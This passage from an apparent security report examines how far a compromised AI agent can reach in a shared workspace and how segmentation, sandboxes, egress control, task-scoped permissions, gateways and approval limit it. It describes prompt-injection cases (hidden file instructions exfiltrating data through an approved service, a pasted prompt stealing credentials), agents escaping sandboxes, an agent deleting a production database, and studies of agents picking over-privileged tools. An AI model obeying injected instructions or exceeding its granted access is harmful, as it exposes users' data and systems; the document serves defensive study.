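#### What a company would need to measure

For spread through files, a rough estimate is

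R ≈ m × f × c

Here m is the average number of clean agents that read a file from each compromised agent, f is the share of those files that carry the instruction, and c is the chance that a reader adopts it. This version assumes that each clean agent reads one such file.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives values for f and c. For GPT-5.6 Luna, they are about 0.42 and 0.69, so R stays below 1 if m is less than about 3.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they are about 0.85 and 1, so m must be less than about 1.2. If two clean agents read files from each compromised one (m = 2), R is about 0.58 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures assume that the attacker's server is available to refresh the text.

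The company has to find m in its own records of which agents read which files. It can estimate f and c by planting harmless test instructions, though a real attacker may find more effective wording.

Published values of R are poor substitutes for a workspace-specific estimate. Zhang and colleagues estimate 4.2 for their most susceptible model by multiplying its measured 84% success rate by an assumed five contacts per agent. With one contact, R would be 0.84 and the expected total would be about six compromised agents. They also expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other messages and people may notice a strange request.

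In the 30-assistant environments, assistants compromised early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. Each average is based on three runs and between 19 and 30 assistants compromised early. Much of the highest average, for Kimi-K2.6, comes from one assistant that compromised 19 others. The researchers also designed the sharing patterns so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily, so the figures are unsuitable as estimates for a typical office. A real company may also use several models, and its staff may delete a strange paragraph before sharing a document.

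The estimate depends on time because m keeps growing as long as clean agents can open the contaminated files. Stopping the agent that wrote those files prevents it from writing more but leaves the existing ones in place. Researchers have studied clean-up much less than spread. Yang and colleagues found little work on recovery when memories and files outlast the original compromise, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence that existing methods repair the later copies.

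## How much do segmentation and isolation reduce the reach?

Segmentation and isolation are meant to lower E, the number of items a compromised agent can reach. Segmentation divides a network or workspace so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Isolation confines the agent's software, for example in a virtual machine, so that it can access only part of the computer it runs on. Most measurements come from computer networks, where segmentation cuts direct access sharply but indirect access much less.

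### Fewer connections, similar reach

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, compared two real networks with and without microsegmentation, which divides a network into small groups of machines and lets only approved traffic pass between them. The networks belonged to a university (300 machines) and a life-care organisation (238 machines). One of the four researchers worked for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

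The researchers based the segmented version of each network on its firewall rules. For the unsegmented version, they assumed that every machine could connect to every other, so a company that already has some restrictions would gain less. They put the overall improvement at 60% to 90%, but the individual measures vary much more widely.

| Measure | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
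| Permitted direct connections | Down 95.5% | Down 94.7% |
| Average steps between connected machines | Up from 1 to 2.14 | Up from 1 to 2.17 |
| Pairs of machines with any route between them | Down 5.6% | Down 27.3% |
| Average estimated risk of compromise | Down 20% | Not calculated |

At the university, about 94% of pairs of machines still had a route between them after segmentation. Shared services such as backups and account management connect to many machines, so an attacker can go through them. The attacker needs about twice as many steps, which slows the attack but barely lowers E.

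The 94% figure is a worst case because it counts every permitted connection as exploitable. The 20% fall in estimated risk takes into account how hard each machine's known flaws are to exploit. On one machine, the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.64. Segmentation reduced the number of ways to reach the flaws but didn't fix any of them.

Counting attack routes overstates the improvement. The number of shortest routes in the university's attack graph fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, but an attacker needs only one route, and the easiest still took two steps.

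#### A quick test of segmentation

Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes a simple score: the share of all pairs of machines that cannot communicate directly. To estimate it, a company picks pairs at random and tests whether they can connect. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the number of pairs it needs is

1.96² ÷ (4 × 0.1²) = 96.04

so 97 pairs are enough, however large the network is. The same method would work for agents and folders, with a test of whether each randomly chosen agent can open a randomly chosen folder.

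A network can score well and still have many open pairs. Even assuming that open pairs are rare, Dube calculates that up to 1.5% of all pairs may be open if all 97 pairs turn out to be blocked. With 50 agents and 2,000 folders, that would be 1,500 open pairs. The score also doesn't count indirect routes. After segmentation, the university's network would score over 90%, even though an attacker could still get from almost any machine to almost any other.

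### Which links are worth cutting?

The choice of which links to cut matters more than the number cut. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) used a large company's logs to model 5,863 users and 4,474 machines. The simulated attacker started on five random machines, used the accounts that could open those machines to get into others, and repeated this until it could reach no new machines.

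In this model, segmentation meant giving employees whose accounts could open several machines a second account for some of them, so that an attacker who stole either account could reach fewer machines. Splitting off 15% of the access permissions cut the share of machines the attacker could reach to nearly a third of its original level. The most effective strategy started with the machines that the most users could open.

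It also created the most new accounts, and the researchers expect some employees to resist using several. This is less of a problem for agents because software can select the right account automatically, but someone still has to track the accounts and revoke old ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested hardening, which makes a connection more difficult to exploit, for example with an extra firewall rule. They used records of real lateral movement among 2,010 machines, covering 2,001 attack paths. Hardening fewer than 1.5% of the connections would have reduced the attacker's reach from nearly all the machines to about 10% of them. An older method had to harden more than 5% of the connections for a similar result.

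These figures probably overstate the protection because they come from a replay of old attacks. A path counted as blocked if it used a hardened connection, but a live attacker could have looked for another connection.

### What happens when someone attacks a segmented network?

In *Breaking Ambient Trust*, Bajaber, Ji and Gao (2026) ran attacks on three test networks modelled on a social media service, a streaming service and Stanford University's backbone network. Firewalls that let only certain machines contact the target blocked just 3% to 5% of the possible routes to it, because the attacker could take over a permitted machine and continue from there.

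The researchers' own system, NetZone, attaches permissions to the user instead of the machine. Suppose Alice may open a server but Bob may not. If Bob breaks into Alice's computer, the program he runs there still has Bob's permissions, so the network blocks its request to the server. NetZone blocked every route in the tests.

It does not protect against someone who logs in with Alice's stolen password. It would probably also miss an instruction planted in a shared file, because the agent that later reads the file acts under its own account and permissions.

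#### A staged ransomware attack

In 2022 Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid the security company Bishop Fox to test segmentation against a simulated ransomware attack. *Zero Trust Speeds Ransomware Response, Illumio-Bishop Fox Test Finds* (Fernandez, 2022) describes a network of 15 Windows servers, divided equally among corporate, staging and production environments, plus two servers for managing accounts and collecting logs. One consultant attacked and another defended. The infection counts come from Illumio's *How Zero Trust Segmentation Stops Ransomware 4X Faster Than Detection and Response*.

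| Defence | How long the attack lasted | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 2 hours 28 minutes, until it succeeded | All machines |
| Detection, with segmentation switched on after an alert | 38 minutes | Not published |
| Detection, with common ransomware ports already blocked | 24 minutes | Two machines |
| Detection, with each application already fenced off | 10 minutes | None |

The results favour segmentation, particularly when it is in place before the attack. But the test was small, and it doesn't separate the effect of segmentation from that of the defender's skill. In the 10-minute case, segmentation stopped the attacker's remote-control software from making outbound connections, but the attacker kept exploring the first machine by hand. The defender then cut the connection, so the test doesn't show how far the attacker would have got with more time.

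Even the strictest rules let every server open public file shares in all three environments. This access did not matter in a 10-minute ransomware attack, but an instruction aimed at AI agents could spread through those shares.

These studies support the idea that dividing a network slows attackers and sometimes confines them. None of them compares the losses of real companies with and without segmentation, and they don't establish a standard percentage reduction that a company could apply to its own blast radius.

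### Dividing a shared workspace

The same approach can be applied to the files, accounts and connectors that agents use.

| Division | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Folders separated by project | An agent on one project can't read or change another project's files |
| A separate identity for each agent | Staff can shut out one agent without stopping the others, and can see which one acted |
| A separate connector and token for each agent | A stolen token opens only one agent's services |
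| Production kept apart from testing | A mistake during a test can't delete live data |
| Backups under a different credential | An agent that deletes the data can't delete the copies |

At PocketOS, one token could delete both the live database and its backups. Either of the last two divisions would have reduced the damage. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, many agents used the same credential for the package store, so the responders could not revoke it for only one agent.

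A single agent with access to every project can undo much of the benefit of separating them. If a company divides 50 agents into ten projects of five, and no agent can read another project's files, an instruction planted in one project can spread to at most five agents, even if each compromised agent would otherwise infect several more. But if one of the 50 reads and writes in every project, perhaps to keep a company-wide summary up to date, the instruction could reach all of them. That agent has the same role as the university's management services, and its permissions are the ones to review first.

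#### Cutting the four-node chain

In the earlier chain, the sales agent writes to a shared folder, and the engineering agent has a 0.5 chance of obeying an instruction planted there. If it obeys, it has a 0.8 chance of getting into the customer database. Removing a link reduces the expected number of nodes reached and the expected loss, which is based on the same illustrative costs as before.

| Link removed | Expected nodes reached | Expected loss |
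|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | $870,000 |
| Engineering agent to database | 2.5 | $70,000 |
| Folder to engineering agent | 2 | $20,000 |
| Sales agent to folder | 1 | $0 |

Stopping the engineering agent from reading the folder lowers the expected reach by about a third, from 2.9 nodes to 2, but lowers the expected loss by almost 98%. Stopping the sales agent from writing to the folder is even safer by these estimates, but the agent could no longer save its work there.

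The improvement disappears if there is another route between the agents. Suppose the sales agent can also post in a chat channel that the engineering agent reads, and the engineering agent is just as likely to obey an instruction there. The expected reach is then still 2.9 nodes after the company closes the folder.

The cut also protects only against attacks that come through the folder. An attacker who compromises the engineering agent directly, perhaps through a malicious software package, still has a 0.8 chance of reaching the database, so the expected loss is $100,000 + 0.8 × $2 million = $1.7 million. In that case, only the link to the database is worth cutting.

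#### What does the company lose?

The engineering agent probably had access to the folder for a reason, such as reading customers' bug reports. If it loses that access, someone has to pass the reports on. Copying whole files would also copy any hidden instructions. Passing on only fixed fields, such as the product, version number and error code, would be safer, but would leave out the customer's description of what went wrong, which may be the most useful part.

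Some of the benefits of agents come from links like these. Anthropic's incident agent, for example, could ask a coding agent for a fix before the responsible engineer arrived. A strict division between the two agents would have prevented that, and the engineer would have had to start from the logs.

*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that small segments limit lateral movement better but are harder to build and keep up to date. Large segments are easier to manage but may need more monitoring. The guidance gives no figures for how much either reduces damage.

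It recommends segmenting one application or group of resources at a time. The organisation first lists everything the application depends on, then writes the rules and runs them in a permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them. This shows which legitimate connections the rules would break. For agents, the trial has to be long enough to include rare tasks. A two-week trial could miss a folder that an agent opens only to prepare the quarterly accounts.

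### Isolating the agent's software

An agent that runs code can also damage the computer it runs on, or read files there unrelated to its task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three ways to prevent this.

| Product | Isolation | What a compromised agent can still harm |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat assistant that can run code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session and anything its connectors reach |
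| Claude Code, a coding agent | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Files in the working folder, plus the secrecy of other files it can read if it finds a way to send them out |
| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user shares with it and anything its connectors reach |

A container separates a program from others on the same machine. Anthropic's container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's own files, so a compromised agent can damage little. The agent is also less useful, because it can't work in a folder the user keeps from one day to the next.

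An operating-system sandbox restricts what an ordinary program can do. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in its working folder, but blocks network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive injected instruction, or a user who approves a request without reading it, can therefore get a command run outside the sandbox.

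A virtual machine has its own operating system and can access only the parts of the real computer that someone connects to it. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers may not be able to judge whether a technical command is safe. The user picks a folder to share, and their stored passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork did not work at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the machine. Only the code that the agent executes still runs inside it. The company says this had little effect on security because the file and network restrictions still apply to that code.

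Cowork can share a folder in three ways: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The third would stop an agent from deleting 2,000 files in seconds. The agent could still overwrite them, so the company also needs to keep old versions.

#### Where the isolation failed

Anthropic reports that the established isolation software it used held up, and that the failures came from what the company had built around that software. This is one company's account of its own products, and it can include only the failures that someone found. But OpenAI's July incident fits the same pattern, because agents escaped their sandboxes through the package store that OpenAI had connected to them.

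Timing caused some of the failures. In three reported flaws, Claude Code processed settings or other input from a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, a developer could trigger an attacker's commands just by opening a downloaded project to review it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before using a project's settings.

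### An approved destination can still leak data

Egress control is meant to stop a compromised agent from sending files to an attacker, usually by limiting it to a list of approved domains. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own service, because the agent can't work without it.

An outside researcher showed how to get data out through that service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The network control allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

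Approving a domain gives the agent every function available there, including functions nobody considered when approving it. Anthropic had approved its service so that the agent could use the model, but the same address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Agents similarly used OpenAI's package store for much more than installing software.

Many office services have this problem because a company and an attacker can both have accounts at the same address. If a company approves a file-sharing site, an agent may be able to upload documents to the attacker's account there as easily as to the company's. A safer rule would also check which account the request uses and what the request does. Anthropic now lets a request through to its service only if it carries the credential issued for that Cowork session, so an attacker's key no longer works.

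An instruction could also spread through approved services. Egress control can block an attacker's server, like the one in the file-sharing experiments, but it may not block a copy of the instruction on a site that the company lets its agents use.

#### When the user passes on the attack

Egress control still helps when the model has no reason to refuse. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

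The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked once someone had pasted it, not how many employees would fall for the email. Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the theft, as would keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

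Staff shared the working prompt from the exercise in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added distinctive text so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up. Companies that investigate such attacks need to store the evidence where their agents can't read it.

### Isolation can make an attack harder to see

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious activity. On a computer running Cowork, this software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

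Isolation can therefore lower E while raising T, the containment time. In the earlier example, the sales agent makes 60 edits a minute, so it can damage at most 600 files if the firm contains it within 10 minutes. Suppose isolation cuts the number of files it can edit from 2,000 to 1,000, but the firm now takes 20 minutes to notice and stop it. The agent then has time for 1,200 edits, so it can damage all 1,000 files, two-thirds more than before.

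This is a reason to set up monitoring inside the isolated environment before using it, particularly where the old monitoring worked well. A slower alert makes no difference for actions that finish before anyone could respond.

### Why connectors reopen a sealed environment

A virtual machine limits what an agent's code can do on the user's computer, but connectors let the agent act outside the virtual machine. An email sent through a connector leaves from the email provider's servers, so the virtual machine's network rules may not apply to it. Some connectors run on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors there because they were hard to audit and maintain inside the virtual machine, and because some had to work with other programs on the computer.

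Suppose the firm runs the sales agent in a virtual machine and shares only one folder of 200 files with it. If the agent also has a connector to the company's document service, it can still read the 20,000 files available through that connector. The isolation protects the rest of the employee's computer but does almost nothing to protect the shared workspace.

Connectors also bring in outside text, which may contain hidden instructions even if a company has checked that the connector's software is safe. Connectors that run on someone else's servers can change after a company approves them, so Anthropic suggests trying unreviewed ones on fake data first. Anthropic's products can also scan what a connector returns before the model reads it. Anthropic prefers this to checking the logs later, because once an injected instruction has caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful,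 authorised request.

The most important limits for a shared workspace therefore have to be set in the connected services. The sales agent needs an account in the document service that can open only the sales project's folder. If the firm gives the agent an employee's full access instead, its reach will be about the same with or without the virtual machine.

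## Can an agent's authority be limited to its task?

An account limited to the sales project's folder still gives the sales agent more access than most of its tasks require. To summarise one customer's history, for example, the agent needs to read a few files but not to send email. Under strict least privilege, the agent could read only those files, and only until it finished the summary.

Companies rarely limit an employee's permissions to a single task because someone would have to change them before each new one. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can try to work out the necessary permissions in advance.

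### How much unnecessary access do agents have?

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. A coding agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If its user connects it with an older type of token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can open. Security researchers have reported an attack that exploits this broad access, in which an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

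Surveys give conflicting results on how common excess access is among agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than they need, according to Security Point Break (2026). But in an Enterprise Management Associates survey for Cequence, 94% were confident that their agents had no excess access, though only 33% had done the work to verify this, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Both surveys measured opinions, not actual permissions, and both sponsors sell security products for agents.

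More direct evidence comes from skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It counted an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeded without it. It found such actions in 6,590 skills, or nearly 10%. One skill, which was supposed to chart the user's working sessions from local records, also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history.

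The 10% figure relies on automated judgements. The system performed well on 200 human-labelled skills, but half of those were over-privileged. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of its findings in a marketplace where most skills are harmless.

### Do agents choose more powerful tools than they need?

An agent may also use excess authority when nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had broader access or skipped safety checks. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal HR system or by writing directly to the employee database.

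The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, so it could try the same tool again or switch to another. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%.

Repeated errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

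Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). When no tool failed, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% and 8% of tasks. When tools failed, they did so in 88% and 70%. The test therefore mostly measures how agents react to failure. Three tools would rarely fail in a row in a real office, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often agents misuse their access at work.

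The original measure also misses some unnecessary use of powerful tools. An agent passes the test if it tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even when retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Counting these cases raises Kimi K2.5's rate of unnecessary use from 18% to 87%.

| Model | Powerful tool used before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool used at any point | Used at any point, with labels and an instruction |
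|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The last column shows the effect of two simple changes. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of privilege, and told the agent to use the least powerful tool and retry after an error. Labels alone mostly led agents to try the ordinary tools first and then escalate to more privileged ones. Adding the instruction prevented escalation more often.

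Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. As a result, it completed only 20% of tasks without the labels and instruction. Stopping is safe, but a company might respond to the low completion rate by giving the agent more access.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also didn't stop it from choosing tools with more access than its task required. Yang and colleagues found that such training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, though Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27% of tasks. Newer models may do better, but a company that needs a firm limit has to withhold the powerful tool.

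### Permissions for one task at a time

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a way to decide which tools to withhold. It works in three steps before the agent starts:

1. A role ceiling sets the most that any agent in a department may have. An engineering agent may read databases, for example, but a legal agent may not.
2. A task classifier, which is a separate model, reads the user's request and predicts which permissions it needs. If an engineer asks for a summary of a page in the company wiki, the agent gets permission to read the wiki and nothing else. The classifier must be more confident to grant a risky permission than a harmless one.
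3. A list of forbidden combinations removes a permission if the remaining set is too dangerous. An agent that can read a database may lose the ability to contact websites, for example.

The combinations are meant to prevent what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a hidden instruction, collect the data and send it to an attacker.

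*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the design on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. A language model wrote 600 requests from the company's staff, and a separate pass labelled each request with the permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

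#### How much access did it remove?

Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions 1 to 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the points an agent would have with every permission, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Most companies already have some role limits, so the role ceiling is the fairer baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the points that remained under the ceiling.

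These percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. When the ceiling and classifier were used together, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Because the test was small, the true rate for similar tasks could plausibly be between 16% and 32%.

Noyan decided in advance that fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed and that the classifier's precision had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, only 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission, but 42% received an unnecessary one, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same settings.

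Forbidding certain pairs of permissions added nothing when the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. With the classifier switched off, the rule removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments and none in the other three. It also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the three affected departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair, but the rule removed one because the department's ceiling contained both.

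#### What would an attacker do?

All 600 requests were legitimate, so the test doesn't show how the system performs under attack. If an attacker can change the task description, the classifier may grant whatever the false description calls for, up to the role ceiling.

An attacker can also wait for a task that gives the agent the permission the attack needs. Suppose the sales agent needs outside email for only 20 of its 100 daily tasks. An instruction planted in a file can't make the agent send outside email during the other 80, but the agent may open the file again during one of the 20. Task-based permissions reduce the opportunities for this attack but don't necessarily prevent it.

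They may also do little to reduce E, the number of items within reach. Noyan's permissions apply to whole services, so an agent that needs one database record can read the entire database. Noyan recommends splitting database access by sensitivity. Similarly, the sales agent would need permission for only one customer's files, because a general permission to read files would expose all 20,000.

### Bounded Agents

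A system that sets permissions before a task begins can't predict whether the agent will take two actions that are forbidden in combination. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that checks each action when the agent attempts it. Every request goes through a gateway outside the model, and the gateway records what the agent may do and what it has already done in that session. The person who starts the task also declares which resources and actions it should involve, and the gateway can block anything else.

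An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations it must not perform (X). When one agent delegates work to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both its own scope and the delegating agent's scope allow, and it must obey the bans from both. Suppose a sales agent may read the sales folder and send email, and it delegates to a research agent whose role lets it read any folder but not send email. The research agent can then read only the sales folder and still can't send email.

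#### A definition and a theorem

Each session also has budgets, including one for cumulative blast radius. The company gives every resource a score from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. Each use of a resource reduces the remaining blast-radius budget.

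Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the set of resources that are within its scope and have a score no higher than its remaining budget:

BR = R ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β − c}

Here β is the agent's budget ceiling and c is the amount already spent. Under the theorem, a sub-agent's blast radius is always contained in that of the agent that delegated to it.

In the proof, the sub-agent's resources are a subset of the first agent's because the gateway keeps only what both scopes allow. The sub-agent's remaining budget is also no larger, because its ceiling can't be higher and all of the first agent's usage counts against it. The first agent could therefore use any resource that the sub-agent can use within its budget. The same argument applies to each further delegation.

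Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1.5 and has used 0.6. It has 0.9 left, enough for the production database. Muruaga's default setting lowers the ceiling by 30% at each delegation, so a sub-agent has a ceiling of 1.05. The sub-agent also inherits the 0.6 already used, which leaves it with 0.45. It can use the shared document but not the customer record or the database.

The theorem limits what a compromised sub-agent can reach but doesn't make the first agent any safer. It also covers only delegation, not influence through shared files.

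#### The test results

Muruaga tested the gateway on 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. In each, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether a model would fall for the attack.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
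|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The bans on combinations provided most of the protection against theft. An agent that had read confidential data could no longer send a message outside. Bans on longer sequences covered indirect routes, such as reading a file, copying it elsewhere and then sending the copy to a colleague.

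Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event when the task also involved writing to the calendar. In the other four, the agent read something and then deleted a file, a combination that was not on the list.

The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations, the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving those actions. The drop ranged from almost nothing on travel tasks to 13 points on Slack tasks with simulated approval.

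The zero for theft is a good result, but Muruaga wrote separate rules for each of the benchmark's four settings, so the test mainly shows that the gateway enforces its rules, not that a company would write equally good ones. An earlier permission system, Progent, also reduced successful attacks to zero in a comparison with hand-written rules.

#### How complete does the list have to be?

Once an agent has performed one action in a listed pair, the gateway refuses the other. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome if, for each outcome, the list contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires.

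Leaving one pair off the list can undo much of the protection. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data (a different set from the 544 tool-choice tasks), but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. The gateway also has to classify each tool correctly. In a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools that export data were labelled in the test as tools that write it.

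A single permitted action can be enough to cause harm. On the InjecAgent benchmark, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded because the gateway doesn't check details such as which account a payment goes to.

The bans may also be weakest on the actions where the sales agent most needs restricting. The gateway can lift the ban on a pair of actions if a declared task explicitly requires both, so an agent whose job is to read customer records and email customers may keep the combination a thief would use. Bans on longer sequences stay in force, but they may not cover a theft that takes only those two actions.

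#### More than one compromised agent

Muruaga's threat model assumes that an attacker has taken over one agent or tool. If the attacker has taken over more, the theorem still applies to each chain, but the gateway records each session's actions separately. One compromised agent can therefore read a confidential file in one session, and another can send the file's contents out in a different session. Muruaga tested an attack split across sessions, and the gateway did not block it.

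The gateway also has to be secure, and every action has to pass through it. But a gateway can't stop an agent or thief from using a token directly, as the PocketOS agent did, so each token needs narrow permissions too.

#### Do parallel sub-agents share a budget?

Muruaga defines the budget along a single chain, in which one agent delegates to the next. The definition doesn't specify what happens when an agent starts several sub-agents at once. In the earlier example, the first agent had 0.9 left and its sub-agent had 0.45. If ten sub-agents each got their own 0.45, each could use 0.40 of its budget to alter a shared document, and together they would use 4.0. The theorem would hold for each sub-agent, but the total would be more than four times what the first agent had left.

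Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa avoid this in their proposal by making all sub-agents share the budget and history of the agent that created them. If one agent has read private data, the restriction on sending it out applies to them all. The restriction remains after the permission to read expires, because the agent may still have the text. The researchers have not yet tested the proposal with real agents. A company using Muruaga's design would need a similar shared record, updated before each action so that two sub-agents couldn't both use the same allowance.

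### When does human approval help?

Muruaga's 8.6-point loss depends on someone being available to approve unusual actions, but many companies are moving away from human approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option.

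Approval works poorly when people have to give it constantly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied, a problem often called approval fatigue.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A company could measure how well approval works by inserting a few fake harmful requests and counting how many people approve.

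One way to preserve users' attention is to send them fewer permission requests. Anthropic's sandbox cut these requests by 84% by letting the agent act within a restricted area without asking.

Software can also decide which actions to approve. Claude Code's auto mode approves safer actions automatically and catches about 83% of overeager behaviour, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. If an agent made four such attempts and the chance of catching each was independent, at least one would get through about half the time (1 − 0.83⁴ = 0.53). Auto mode can therefore replace many routine approvals, but it is a poor last defence against irreversible actions.

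People also supervise agents by interrupting them when needed instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more. This can work for a long coding task, where the user has time to notice the agent going wrong. It wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

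Approval is most useful for rare actions with serious consequences, provided the reviewer understands them. The request should describe the action's effect in plain terms, such as "delete the live customer database". This description should come from the service that will carry out the action, because a compromised agent could write a misleading one.

The approval also has to apply to one exact action. In Muruaga's design, an approval works once and covers only the recipient, content and other details that the person saw, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless email and then send a different one.

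Grouping related requests can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in individual requests. In an attack simulated by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, an agent summarising public issues asks for access to one private repository after another. The owner sees a combined request for 22 of them, which is much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

For the sales agent, the firm could require approval before the agent emails a new outside address or shares a whole folder. Requiring approval for every edit would be impractical, because at 60 edits a minute the reviewer would have one second for each.

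## What do rate limits and action budgets prevent?

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which lowers r in the bound min(E, r × T). An action budget caps the total instead, for example at 50 calls in one session. Unlike approval, neither needs a reviewer. Because software can enforce both without judging whether an action is harmful, they also work against attacks that nobody foresaw, but they can delay legitimate work too.

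### The virus throttle

Rate limits were an early defence against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues in *Internet Quarantine* (2003).

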